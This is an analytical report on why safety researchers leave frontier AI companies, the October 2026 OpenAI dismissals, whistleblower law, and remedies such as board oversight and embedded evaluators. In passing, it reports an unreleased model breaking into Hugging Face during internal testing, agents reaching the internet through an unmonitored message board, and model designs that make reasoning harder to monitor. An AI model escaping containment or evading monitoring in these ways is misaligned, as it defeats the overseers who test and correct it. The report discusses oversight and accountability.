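The table classifies eight first-hand accounts by the reasons each person gave for leaving. It leaves out the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who did not resign. A dash marks a detail without a reliable source.

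| Person and post | Left or went public | Reasons given | Next step | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, Superalignment co-lead | May 2024 | Resources; trust in leaders | Anthropic | Altman agreed there was more to do |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, senior adviser | Oct 2024 | Publishing; outside work | Planned a policy nonprofit | Supported the decision |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, safety researcher | Jan 2025 | Trust in the industry | – | – |
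| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research | Feb 2026 | Unclear; pressure on values | Planned to study poetry | – |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | 2026 | Trust in leaders; influence | – | Hassabis says principles are unchanged |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, AGI safety team | Sep 2026 | Trust in the industry | – | – |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, researcher | Sep 2026 | Trust in the industry | – | – |
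| David Robinson, OpenAI, safety transparency lead | Oct 2026 | Trust in the company; influence | – | Says it pauses or holds back models when needed |

Six of the eight people who left had lost trust in their leaders, their company or the industry. Three complained about resources or influence, and only Brundage emphasized publishing as a reason. Someone else could classify a few of these departures differently, especially Sharma's.

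Safety staff who publish their reasons for leaving are a selected group, so their accounts don't show that three-quarters of all departing safety staff leave over trust. Suppose 40 safety staff leave, 8 because they no longer trust the company and 32 for better jobs. If half of the first group and one in sixteen of the second write about it, there will be four essays about trust and two about careers. Two-thirds of the essays would be about trust, although only a fifth of the staff left over it.

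Stated reasons can also be incomplete. Few people who leave for a higher salary would write an essay about it, and a researcher who had quarrelled with her manager might sincerely describe the quarrel as a disagreement about safety. Safety concerns can be understated too, because someone who hopes to work in the industry again may leave out their harshest criticism, and contracts have kept others from criticising their employers at all.

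Exhaustion is easy to miss as a reason for leaving. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes burnout among Google DeepMind staff in general, not safety staff specifically. Robinson's complaint about sprinting suggests that concerns about pace are hard to separate from concerns about principle. A safety team that is always preparing the next launch has less time to think, and its members may lose trust partly because they are tired.

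Coxon is one counterexample to the wealth explanation, because he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Axios adds that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock. Money probably matters mainly because it lets people act on doubts they already had. A company could test this by comparing how many people leave just before and just after vesting dates, but outsiders don't have the records.

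### Joining a rival or leaving the industry

Where safety staff go next can show whether they object to one employer or to the whole industry. Someone who thinks no company should be building these models is unlikely to join a competitor, while someone who thinks only that OpenAI does it badly might go to Anthropic. Anthropic began this way, when its founders left OpenAI.

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Fortune's *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (2024) covered Schulman's exit that August. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment, not because OpenAI failed to support such research. Without that denial, observers would probably have counted his departure as another protest. He left Anthropic for another company in early 2025.

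SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Part of that gap may come from the companies' different sizes. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers and the same fraction of each company's engineers switched, four would go to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI. The figure also covers all engineers, not just safety staff, and they may have wanted faster-growing shares as much as a more careful employer.

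Senior researchers change companies for many reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). A safety researcher who changes employers in such a market may have left simply because of a good offer.

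Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 went against the usual direction. It suggests that safety staff did not generally think OpenAI was beyond help, since the company recruited its head of preparedness from its more cautious rival soon after advertising the post. Scandinaro may have wanted the senior post and the pay, or may have thought that a careful person could do more good at the less cautious company, but he evidently had not ruled out working there.

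Others have left frontier AI companies altogether. Brundage planned to work for a nonprofit, and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became research director of the Institute for Law & AI in 2024. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving the industry. He thought OpenAI's staff did not fully grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first".

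The public objections have probably shifted since 2024 from one employer towards the whole industry. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities and could see Anthropic as an alternative. Robinson's proposals are for all frontier AI companies, and Engels and Chughtai warned about the pace of the field. There are few cases, and many moves between companies never reach the news. But Anthropic will find it harder to attract people disillusioned with OpenAI if its own head of alignment science says the company is not clearly on track to solve the problem they care about.

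## What can safety staff disclose without losing their jobs or shares?

The law protects safety staff at a frontier AI company in California who take evidence of a catastrophic risk to their managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. They can usually criticise the company in public after they leave. But staff can still lose their jobs and any unvested shares for showing confidential material to an outside researcher, evaluator or journalist, whatever their reasons.

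### Three restraints on speech

Almost everyone who joins an AI company accepts a confidentiality duty, which bars them from sharing information that isn't public, such as test results, model designs or launch plans, even after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even if it rests entirely on public facts. A former employee who writes that OpenAI rushes its tests would break such an agreement without revealing anything secret. One who sends a friend an unpublished test score while praising the company would break only the confidentiality duty.

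An employer's power over equity can make the other two much more frightening, even though it isn't a rule about speech. People who lose their jobs normally lose their unvested shares too. If the contracts allow it, a company may also cancel vested shares or exclude former employees from organised share sales.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked until May 2024

OpenAI combined all three restraints:

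1. Employees earned units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's future profits. The units vested over several years.
2. When employees left, the equity documents required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep even their vested units. OpenAI gave some people only seven days to sign the papers it sent them.
3. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. It also barred them from revealing that the clause existed.
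4. If they refused to sign, or signed and then criticised the company, OpenAI could cancel their vested units. It could also exclude them from share sales.

Suppose a researcher resigned with $2 million in vested units and $1 million in unvested ones. At almost any technology company, she would expect to lose the unvested $1 million. At OpenAI, refusing to sign also put at risk the $2 million she had already earned. The secrecy clause allowed the practice to last, because the people who knew most about it had promised not to mention it.

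Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he quit in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Vox, an American news site, revealed the exit terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature makes him responsible for the terms, though it doesn't prove he knew about them, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely.

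Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. In June it agreed to let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat alone could have deterred people from speaking.

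### What the companies promise now

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, lets staff report problems anonymously through a hotline and says that nothing in their agreements stops them from going to a government agency. David Robinson's essay of October 2026 is decent evidence that OpenAI has in fact dropped its non-disparagement rule, because he called the company's culture broken in a national magazine and it responded with arguments rather than legal action. Confidentiality is now the main restraint on what OpenAI staff can disclose.

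Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The current version of the policy lets staff report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it is unconfirmed whether it keeps the October 2024 wording.

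Google DeepMind says the least publicly about what its safety staff can disclose. Its parent company's code of conduct covers them and forbids retaliation against people who report misconduct in good faith, but DeepMind doesn't appear to publish its own policy on safety disclosures. Many of DeepMind's staff work in London, where British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and voids any contract term that forbids such a report.

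### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

All three had also worked on "monitorability", which is how easily people can check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with a leak on this subject. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance but make its reasoning less visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the security team called the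 three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages.

California law generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts and messages, except when investigating suspected misconduct. The request may therefore have been lawful, but it would probably alarm staff whose jobs involve talking to outside researchers.

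OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini reports that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. The three answered on 8 October with a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say that the article harmed their own work, because they were trying to persuade companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor.

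Each of them has a different story:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he discussed this with directors and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In his exit call, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations.
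- **Wang** says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies retaliating. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, the company said "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable, and set clear rules for working with outside groups.

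Both sides agree on the date of the dismissals and on Korbak's role, but they dispute almost everything needed to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did they share confidential information outside the company? | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI has not said publicly what it was | No |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes, and each of them broke the rules more than once | No; they followed the norms of the time |
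| Was contact with METR the reason? | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says it was the only reason he heard |
| Was their safety work the reason? | No | Balesni says yes, and calls the stated grounds a pretext |

The researchers' version is more detailed, which counts slightly in its favour. But employers often say little about dismissals because of privacy and possible lawsuits, so OpenAI's silence isn't good evidence that it lacks proof. The disappearing messages are also weak evidence, since many careful people use that setting routinely. The setting may also have deleted the best evidence of what the three did or didn't share.

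Even if OpenAI found real breaches, it could have punished the three more harshly because they were inconvenient. The most useful evidence would be how it treated similar breaches by people who had not argued for outside scrutiny. If Wang's account is complete, dismissal was a very severe response to one email, but OpenAI says the account isn't complete.

The company also had reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

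The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR in the on-site assessments it announced in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking openly, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI replied. As of early December, no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the dismissals, and none of the three is publicly known to have sued.

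### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had earlier dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, in April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety before moving to reasoning research. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information the two had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*).

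Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and sent it to some of the directors. According to *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 blog post by thezvi, the leak was the main official reason for his dismissal. But Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

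If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his case is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything public about the 2026 dismissals, because the company would have linked his punishment to a report made to its board. Korbak and Balesni had a better reason than he did to talk to outsiders, since their jobs required it. Office politics could have mattered as much as safety in Aschenbrenner's 2024 case, because he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier.

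Both episodes show a weakness in OpenAI's rules. Safety researchers often need advice from outside experts, and they have to judge which details are too sensitive to share. If the company can overrule that judgement months later, careful researchers will stop asking.

Some disputed dismissals don't involve leaks. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive named by Tech Brew, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

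### Who has legal protection?

Four sets of rules matter most to people at these companies.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
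| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former workers | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company's internal channel or a public authority; in some cases the public |
| US securities law | Anyone who contacts the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with broader protection for staff of listed companies | A possible securities violation, such as misleading investors | The SEC; at listed companies also a manager, another federal agency or Congress |

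**SB 53** can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, because it requires only reasonable cause for her belief. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. If the employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help someone like Beiermeister if the law covers her report, though the word "catastrophic" in the law excludes most complaints about ordinary products.

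The three researchers were probably covered employees, but neither METR nor Greenblatt is on SB 53's list of recipients. If the researchers sued under this law, they would do better to argue that OpenAI had punished them for warnings they gave inside the company.

The EU rules protect more people. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act by the deadline or if the public is in imminent danger. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has also run a tool for anonymous reports. But an engineer whose contract and office are in San Francisco may struggle to use a European law against an American employer.

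**US securities law** bars any company, listed or not, from using a confidentiality agreement to keep someone from contacting the SEC. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made people give up whistleblower rewards. People complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024, but no public penalty seems to have followed. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should have given its staff the broader protection in the table. An unsafe model isn't a securities violation by itself, so an employee needs to link the danger to something the company told investors.

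Congress has not filled the remaining gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. Sayidali and colleagues note that many of the risks that worried employees in 2024 weren't illegal. Dismissed staff could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue to get their jobs back and receive double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

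The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

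### The same test result, sent to two places

Suppose a tester at a large frontier AI company in California finds that a model gives novices serious help with making a pathogen. The company's public report describes the model as safe in this respect, and her manager tells her to leave the result out of the files. She sends it to the state attorney general.

She has strong protection because testing for such dangers is her job, the attorney general is on SB 53's list, and a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk breaks that law. A federal law also protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. She should still send only what the report requires, because copying thousands of unrelated files would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

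Suppose a colleague sends the same result to a friend at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The friend may understand it much better than a state lawyer would, but he doesn't work for a public authority and isn't a manager or investigator inside the company, so neither SB 53 nor the federal trade secrets law clearly protects the colleague. European law probably wouldn't either, because the colleague has neither reported to an authority nor told the public. The company could dismiss him for breaking his confidentiality duty, even if everything he wrote was true.

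He would be in a much better position if the company had hired the nonprofit and authorised him to share test results with it. Even then, he and his managers might later disagree about what the permission covered, which seems close to what happened to Korbak. A written list of what he may share would protect him better than a manager's general encouragement. Without such a list, he could take the result to a lawyer, who can help him report it to the attorney general.

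Either employee could still lose unvested shares, and even the tester might have to win a long legal case before she recovered anything.

### The "Right to Warn" proposals

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, and three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

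1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

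OpenAI had accepted most of the letter's first point before the letter appeared. SB 53 now requires part of the second, but not the independent organisation, which the tester's colleague would have needed.

The fourth is the hardest to accept. It would let one employee decide that the other processes had failed and publish material that helps a rival copy a model or a criminal attack it. If the employee was wrong, the company could not make the material secret again. A company that spends billions on research can hardly leave the decision to publish to each of its thousands of staff.

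Supporters can reply that, under the letter's proposal, people would publish only as a last resort, after first using an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Many warnings also don't require revealing technical secrets. For example, an employee can reveal that a company skipped a promised test without explaining how its model works.

That reply doesn't cover a case like Astra's design. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, the safety problem and the trade secret are the same fact, so nobody can give a useful warning without revealing something about the secret. The best solution is probably for staff to report to someone with the expertise to understand the design and a legal duty to keep it secret, such as a government institute or an approved evaluator. Staff would then rarely need to go public, and the fourth commitment would matter much less.

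The letter also gave few concrete examples of danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to the signatories, but observed that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That criticism was fair in 2024 but is less so after the Hugging Face break-in. Confidentiality duties may explain why the signatories said so little.

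### Do people use the internal channels?

No frontier AI company appears to publish how many safety concerns its staff report or how it handles those reports. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting process. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they don't have to publish anything about them.

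The best-known warning reached OpenAI's executives but did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Two employees told them months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives answered that slowing the tests down would put the launch schedule at risk. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, Constantin reports.

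A hotline wouldn't have solved that problem, because the executives already knew. A formal report under SB 53 might have done more, because the warning would have gone past them to the directors, but a quarterly report could easily arrive after the test had finished. For urgent dangers, staff need a way to reach the board's safety committee within days.

Even published figures would be hard to interpret. A company with three reports a year might have few problems, or its staff might have decided after October 2026 that reporting wasn't worth the risk. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had seen a serious safety problem, and whether they had reported it, would help show which explanation was right.

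## Does turnover weaken safety work, and what might reduce the harm?

Turnover probably weakens safety work at AI companies somewhat, but nobody has shown this with data from those companies. In other industries, organisations that lose more staff tend to have slightly worse safety records. Bad conditions may partly explain this, because they both cause accidents and drive people away.

### How departures could hurt or help

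When safety staff leave, a company can lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, a tester might remember that a model passed last year's biology test only because the questions resembled its training data. If she leaves, her successor may reuse the test and trust the result. There seems to be no documented case of this at a frontier AI company. But even when staff stay, what they know may not reach the people who need it. The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage of July 2026 didn't know about the agents' message board, which colleagues had found in May.

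Departures can also leave research unfinished. Before OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was negotiating limits on such models with other companies, according to Korbak and colleagues. It is unconfirmed who took over either task.

Departures may leave fewer people willing to object, because employees notice what happens to those who do. The letter in which Korbak and colleagues raised this concern also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If far fewer sign the next one, that would be better evidence that employees are afraid to object than either side's claims.

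Strong candidates might avoid a post that people usually leave within a year. There is no good AI example of this either. OpenAI filled its head of preparedness post soon after advertising it, though outsiders don't know who turned the job down.

Turnover may also help safety work, because a new leader may correct mistakes that the previous one had stopped noticing. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of training in August 2026, weeks after Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain took charge of safety, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a much more likely reason than the change of leaders.

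There is clearer evidence that people who leave take useful skills elsewhere. METR, which investigated OpenAI's break-in, began as a project at the research centre Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike took his alignment research to Anthropic. People also move from outside organisations to AI companies. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. A departure can therefore hurt one company and still be good for safety overall, depending on where the person goes and how hard they are to replace.

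### What research on other organisations found

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 48 samples. The average correlation between turnover and performance was only −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. It was stronger for managers (−0.08) and for measures of quality and safety (−0.12).

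Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw's meta-analysis of 110 independent samples, published the same year, found an overall correlation of −0.15. The correlation was about the same for resignations but almost zero for dismissals, perhaps because companies often dismiss people who were doing the job badly.

These relationships are weak. If turnover and safety both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.12 means that about 54% of organisations with below-average turnover have above-average safety, compared with 46% of those with above-average turnover. A company worried about a catastrophe might still care about a difference that small.

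*Collective turnover*, a later analysis of 159 studies, found that people are more likely to leave when their colleagues do, and that the link between turnover and poor performance is stronger when managers leave too. Both findings matter for small safety teams. The link is also nonlinear, so the same number of extra departures may matter more at some levels of turnover than at others.

### Nurses, doctors and deaths in English hospitals

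The best evidence on safety itself comes from health care. Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024), in *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, studied all 148 acute trusts, the public bodies that run England's general hospitals, from 2010 to 2019. They used payroll records for 236,000 nurses and 41,800 senior doctors to calculate the share of staff who left each trust every month. They then compared this share with deaths within 30 days among patients admitted the following month, adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses.

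The average trust lost 2.35% of its nurses a month. In months when the rate was one standard deviation higher, about 20 more nurses left and there were 35 more deaths per 100,000 admissions, a 1.3% rise from the average of 2,690. For senior doctors, a similar rise meant about seven more leaving and 14 more deaths per 100,000. Moscelli and colleagues found no clear link for planned admissions, where few patients die.

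Moscelli and colleagues compare each trust with itself within the same year, so a trust that is badly run all year can't produce the result by itself. A short crisis still could, such as a severe flu outbreak that exhausts nurses and kills patients in the same weeks. The researchers control for the season, but they warn that other factors could explain their findings and that they have not shown cause and effect.

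Two of their side results are interesting for AI companies. The link for senior doctors appeared only in trusts where few of them usually left, which suggests that unexpected losses do the most harm. Mortality was slightly lower when more trainee doctors left. Moscelli and colleagues suggest this is because teaching hospitals have better facilities and more trainees, but that is not very convincing, since comparing each trust with itself should remove most of that difference. Trainees rotate on a timetable, so hospitals may instead be coping well with departures they can plan for.

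The harm linked to turnover may also come from inexperience. *Nurse Practice Environment, Job Satisfaction, and Turnover and Patient Falls* found more falls where more nurses left, and it raises the possibility that experience and time on the unit explain the link. If the same is true of AI safety teams, replacing five departing staff with experienced people should do much less harm than replacing them with beginners.

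Hospitals are a loose comparison. The average trust had about 1,700 nurses doing similar work, while an AI company may have only one or two people who understand a particular test. Losing one of them could matter far more than losing one nurse, or not at all if the test is no longer useful.

### Bad conditions can cause both

Safety staff turnover and serious incidents could rise together because rushed work causes both. Suppose ten AI companies rush and ten are careful, and departures never cause incidents. Each year, the rushed companies lose 30% of their safety staff and each has a 20% chance of a serious incident, while the careful ones lose 10% and each has a 5% chance. A researcher would find, on average, four times as many incidents at the high-turnover companies. Forcing everyone to stay would prevent none of them, but slowing down might reduce both turnover and incidents.

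This explanation has some support. According to *Collective turnover*, shared attitudes and perceptions among staff are among the strongest influences on how many leave. The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, argues that investing in workplace safety also helps employers keep staff. The Council campaigns for such investment, so it isn't a neutral source, but the idea is plausible.

At OpenAI, the order of events rules out some popular explanations that blame turnover. The reported break-up of the preparedness team came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't have caused the break-in. Agents had already reached the internet in May, before Johannes Heidecke told staff he was leaving. David Robinson gave the break-in as one of his reasons for resigning, so in his case the incident contributed to turnover.

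### What could researchers measure at AI companies?

Four measures would be useful, but each could mislead.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before a release | Whether a depleted team has to rush | Automated tests can do more in less time |
| Missed framework commitments | Whether promised work stops when people leave | A company can rewrite a promise, or make only easy ones |
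| Safety publications | Whether research continues | Papers often appear long after the work, and companies may hold some back |
| Serious incidents | Whether safety gets worse | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

No frontier AI company appears to publish all four alongside consistent figures on who left. Even with perfect records, if the true correlation were −0.12, a researcher would need about 540 yearly observations for an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, and five companies would take more than a century to produce that many. With four years of data from those companies, the researcher could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or stronger, which is far larger than any in the meta-analyses.

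Researchers could learn more from departures unrelated to conditions at the company, such as those caused by illness or the scheduled end of an academic's leave. They could follow the person's tasks for a year and see which ones stopped. There would be few such cases, but studying them would separate the effect of losing someone from the effect of the conditions that made others want to leave.

### Keeping a safety leader in post

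Most of the remedies below come from banking or public service, and few people seem to have proposed them specifically for AI safety leaders. Embedding outside evaluators is the main exception.

**A fixed term** of, say, four years would protect a leader who gives unwelcome advice, provided the rules also limit dismissal, and it might attract better candidates. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term partly to provide this protection, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

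A fixed term also can't stop a leader from resigning. Of the eight completed tenures with known dates at OpenAI and Anthropic, four ended when the leader left the company and four when the leader moved to other work inside it. A fixed term could have prevented at most the four moves, and some of those leaders may have wanted to move. It would also make a poor leader harder to replace.

Requiring **board consent for dismissal** is meant to ease safety leaders' fear of losing their jobs. European Union law bars banks from removing their head of risk without approval from the directors who supervise management. The closest proposal for AI companies is probably Schuett's, for an internal audit function that would answer to the board.

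None of the eight stays is publicly known to have ended in dismissal, so a rule limited to dismissals might have changed nothing. It should also cover reassignment and any reorganisation that removes most of the leader's staff. Even then, executives could make the job so unpleasant that the leader resigned. The rule is still worth having because it would take little effort to apply and would force the chief executive to give the directors a reason.

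### Getting bad news to directors

**A direct line to the board** would help when a safety leader objects and the chief executive doesn't want to hear it. The same EU law gives a bank's head of risk direct access to the supervising directors when necessary. But executives may stop confiding in someone who can go over their heads. Regular private meetings with directors would reduce this risk, because talking to them would no longer look like an accusation.

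**Exit interviews by directors** would tell the board why people leave before the company settles on its own explanation. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement, the company must describe it publicly, but no such rule covers a head of safety. Exit interviews come too late to keep the person, and someone who needs a reference or hopes to sell shares may hold back criticism. Directors should therefore also interview some of the people who stay. If directors had asked the test team in June 2026 what worried it most, they might have heard about the missing monitoring.

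### Recording what staff know

**Written handovers** address lost knowledge most directly. British banks already have a duty to arrange handovers of this kind, and there is decent evidence that structured handovers help in hospitals. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced a standard method for passing patients from one doctor to the next. The study compared errors before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

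A safety leader's handover might have to cover two years of tests and arguments, compared with a single night for a hospital handover. Much of what the leader knows is skill that nobody can write down, and people whom the company dismisses suddenly, as OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues, have neither the time nor much reason to write good handover notes. A running record would work better. It could include what each important test measures, where the test is weak, who objected to the conclusion and who overruled them. Company lawyers may dislike such a record because a court could demand it later.

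**Published staffing figures** would show directors, regulators and applicants when a team is shrinking. The US government has published nurse turnover at individual nursing homes since 2022. The English hospital study was possible only because the health service keeps monthly records of who works where. AI companies could give similar records to a trusted researcher without publishing names.

Under this remedy, a company can improve its numbers without improving its safety work, so the figures would also have to show seniority.

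### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within the company and see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before a launch come too late to prevent harm during internal use and reveal little about whether the company's monitoring covers everything. Apollo would get more work from this arrangement, but the break-in at Hugging Face strongly supports its argument because it happened during an internal test.

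Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The four pilots OpenAI announced in November are more limited. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Task | Length | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
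| Apollo Research | Check whether models work against their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
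| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The limit on Transluce is serious because, under these terms, it could not have told the public what it found in the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have known, because it receives the full report. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In its framework, OpenAI doesn't promise its own safety leaders a comparable route when the chief executive overrules them.

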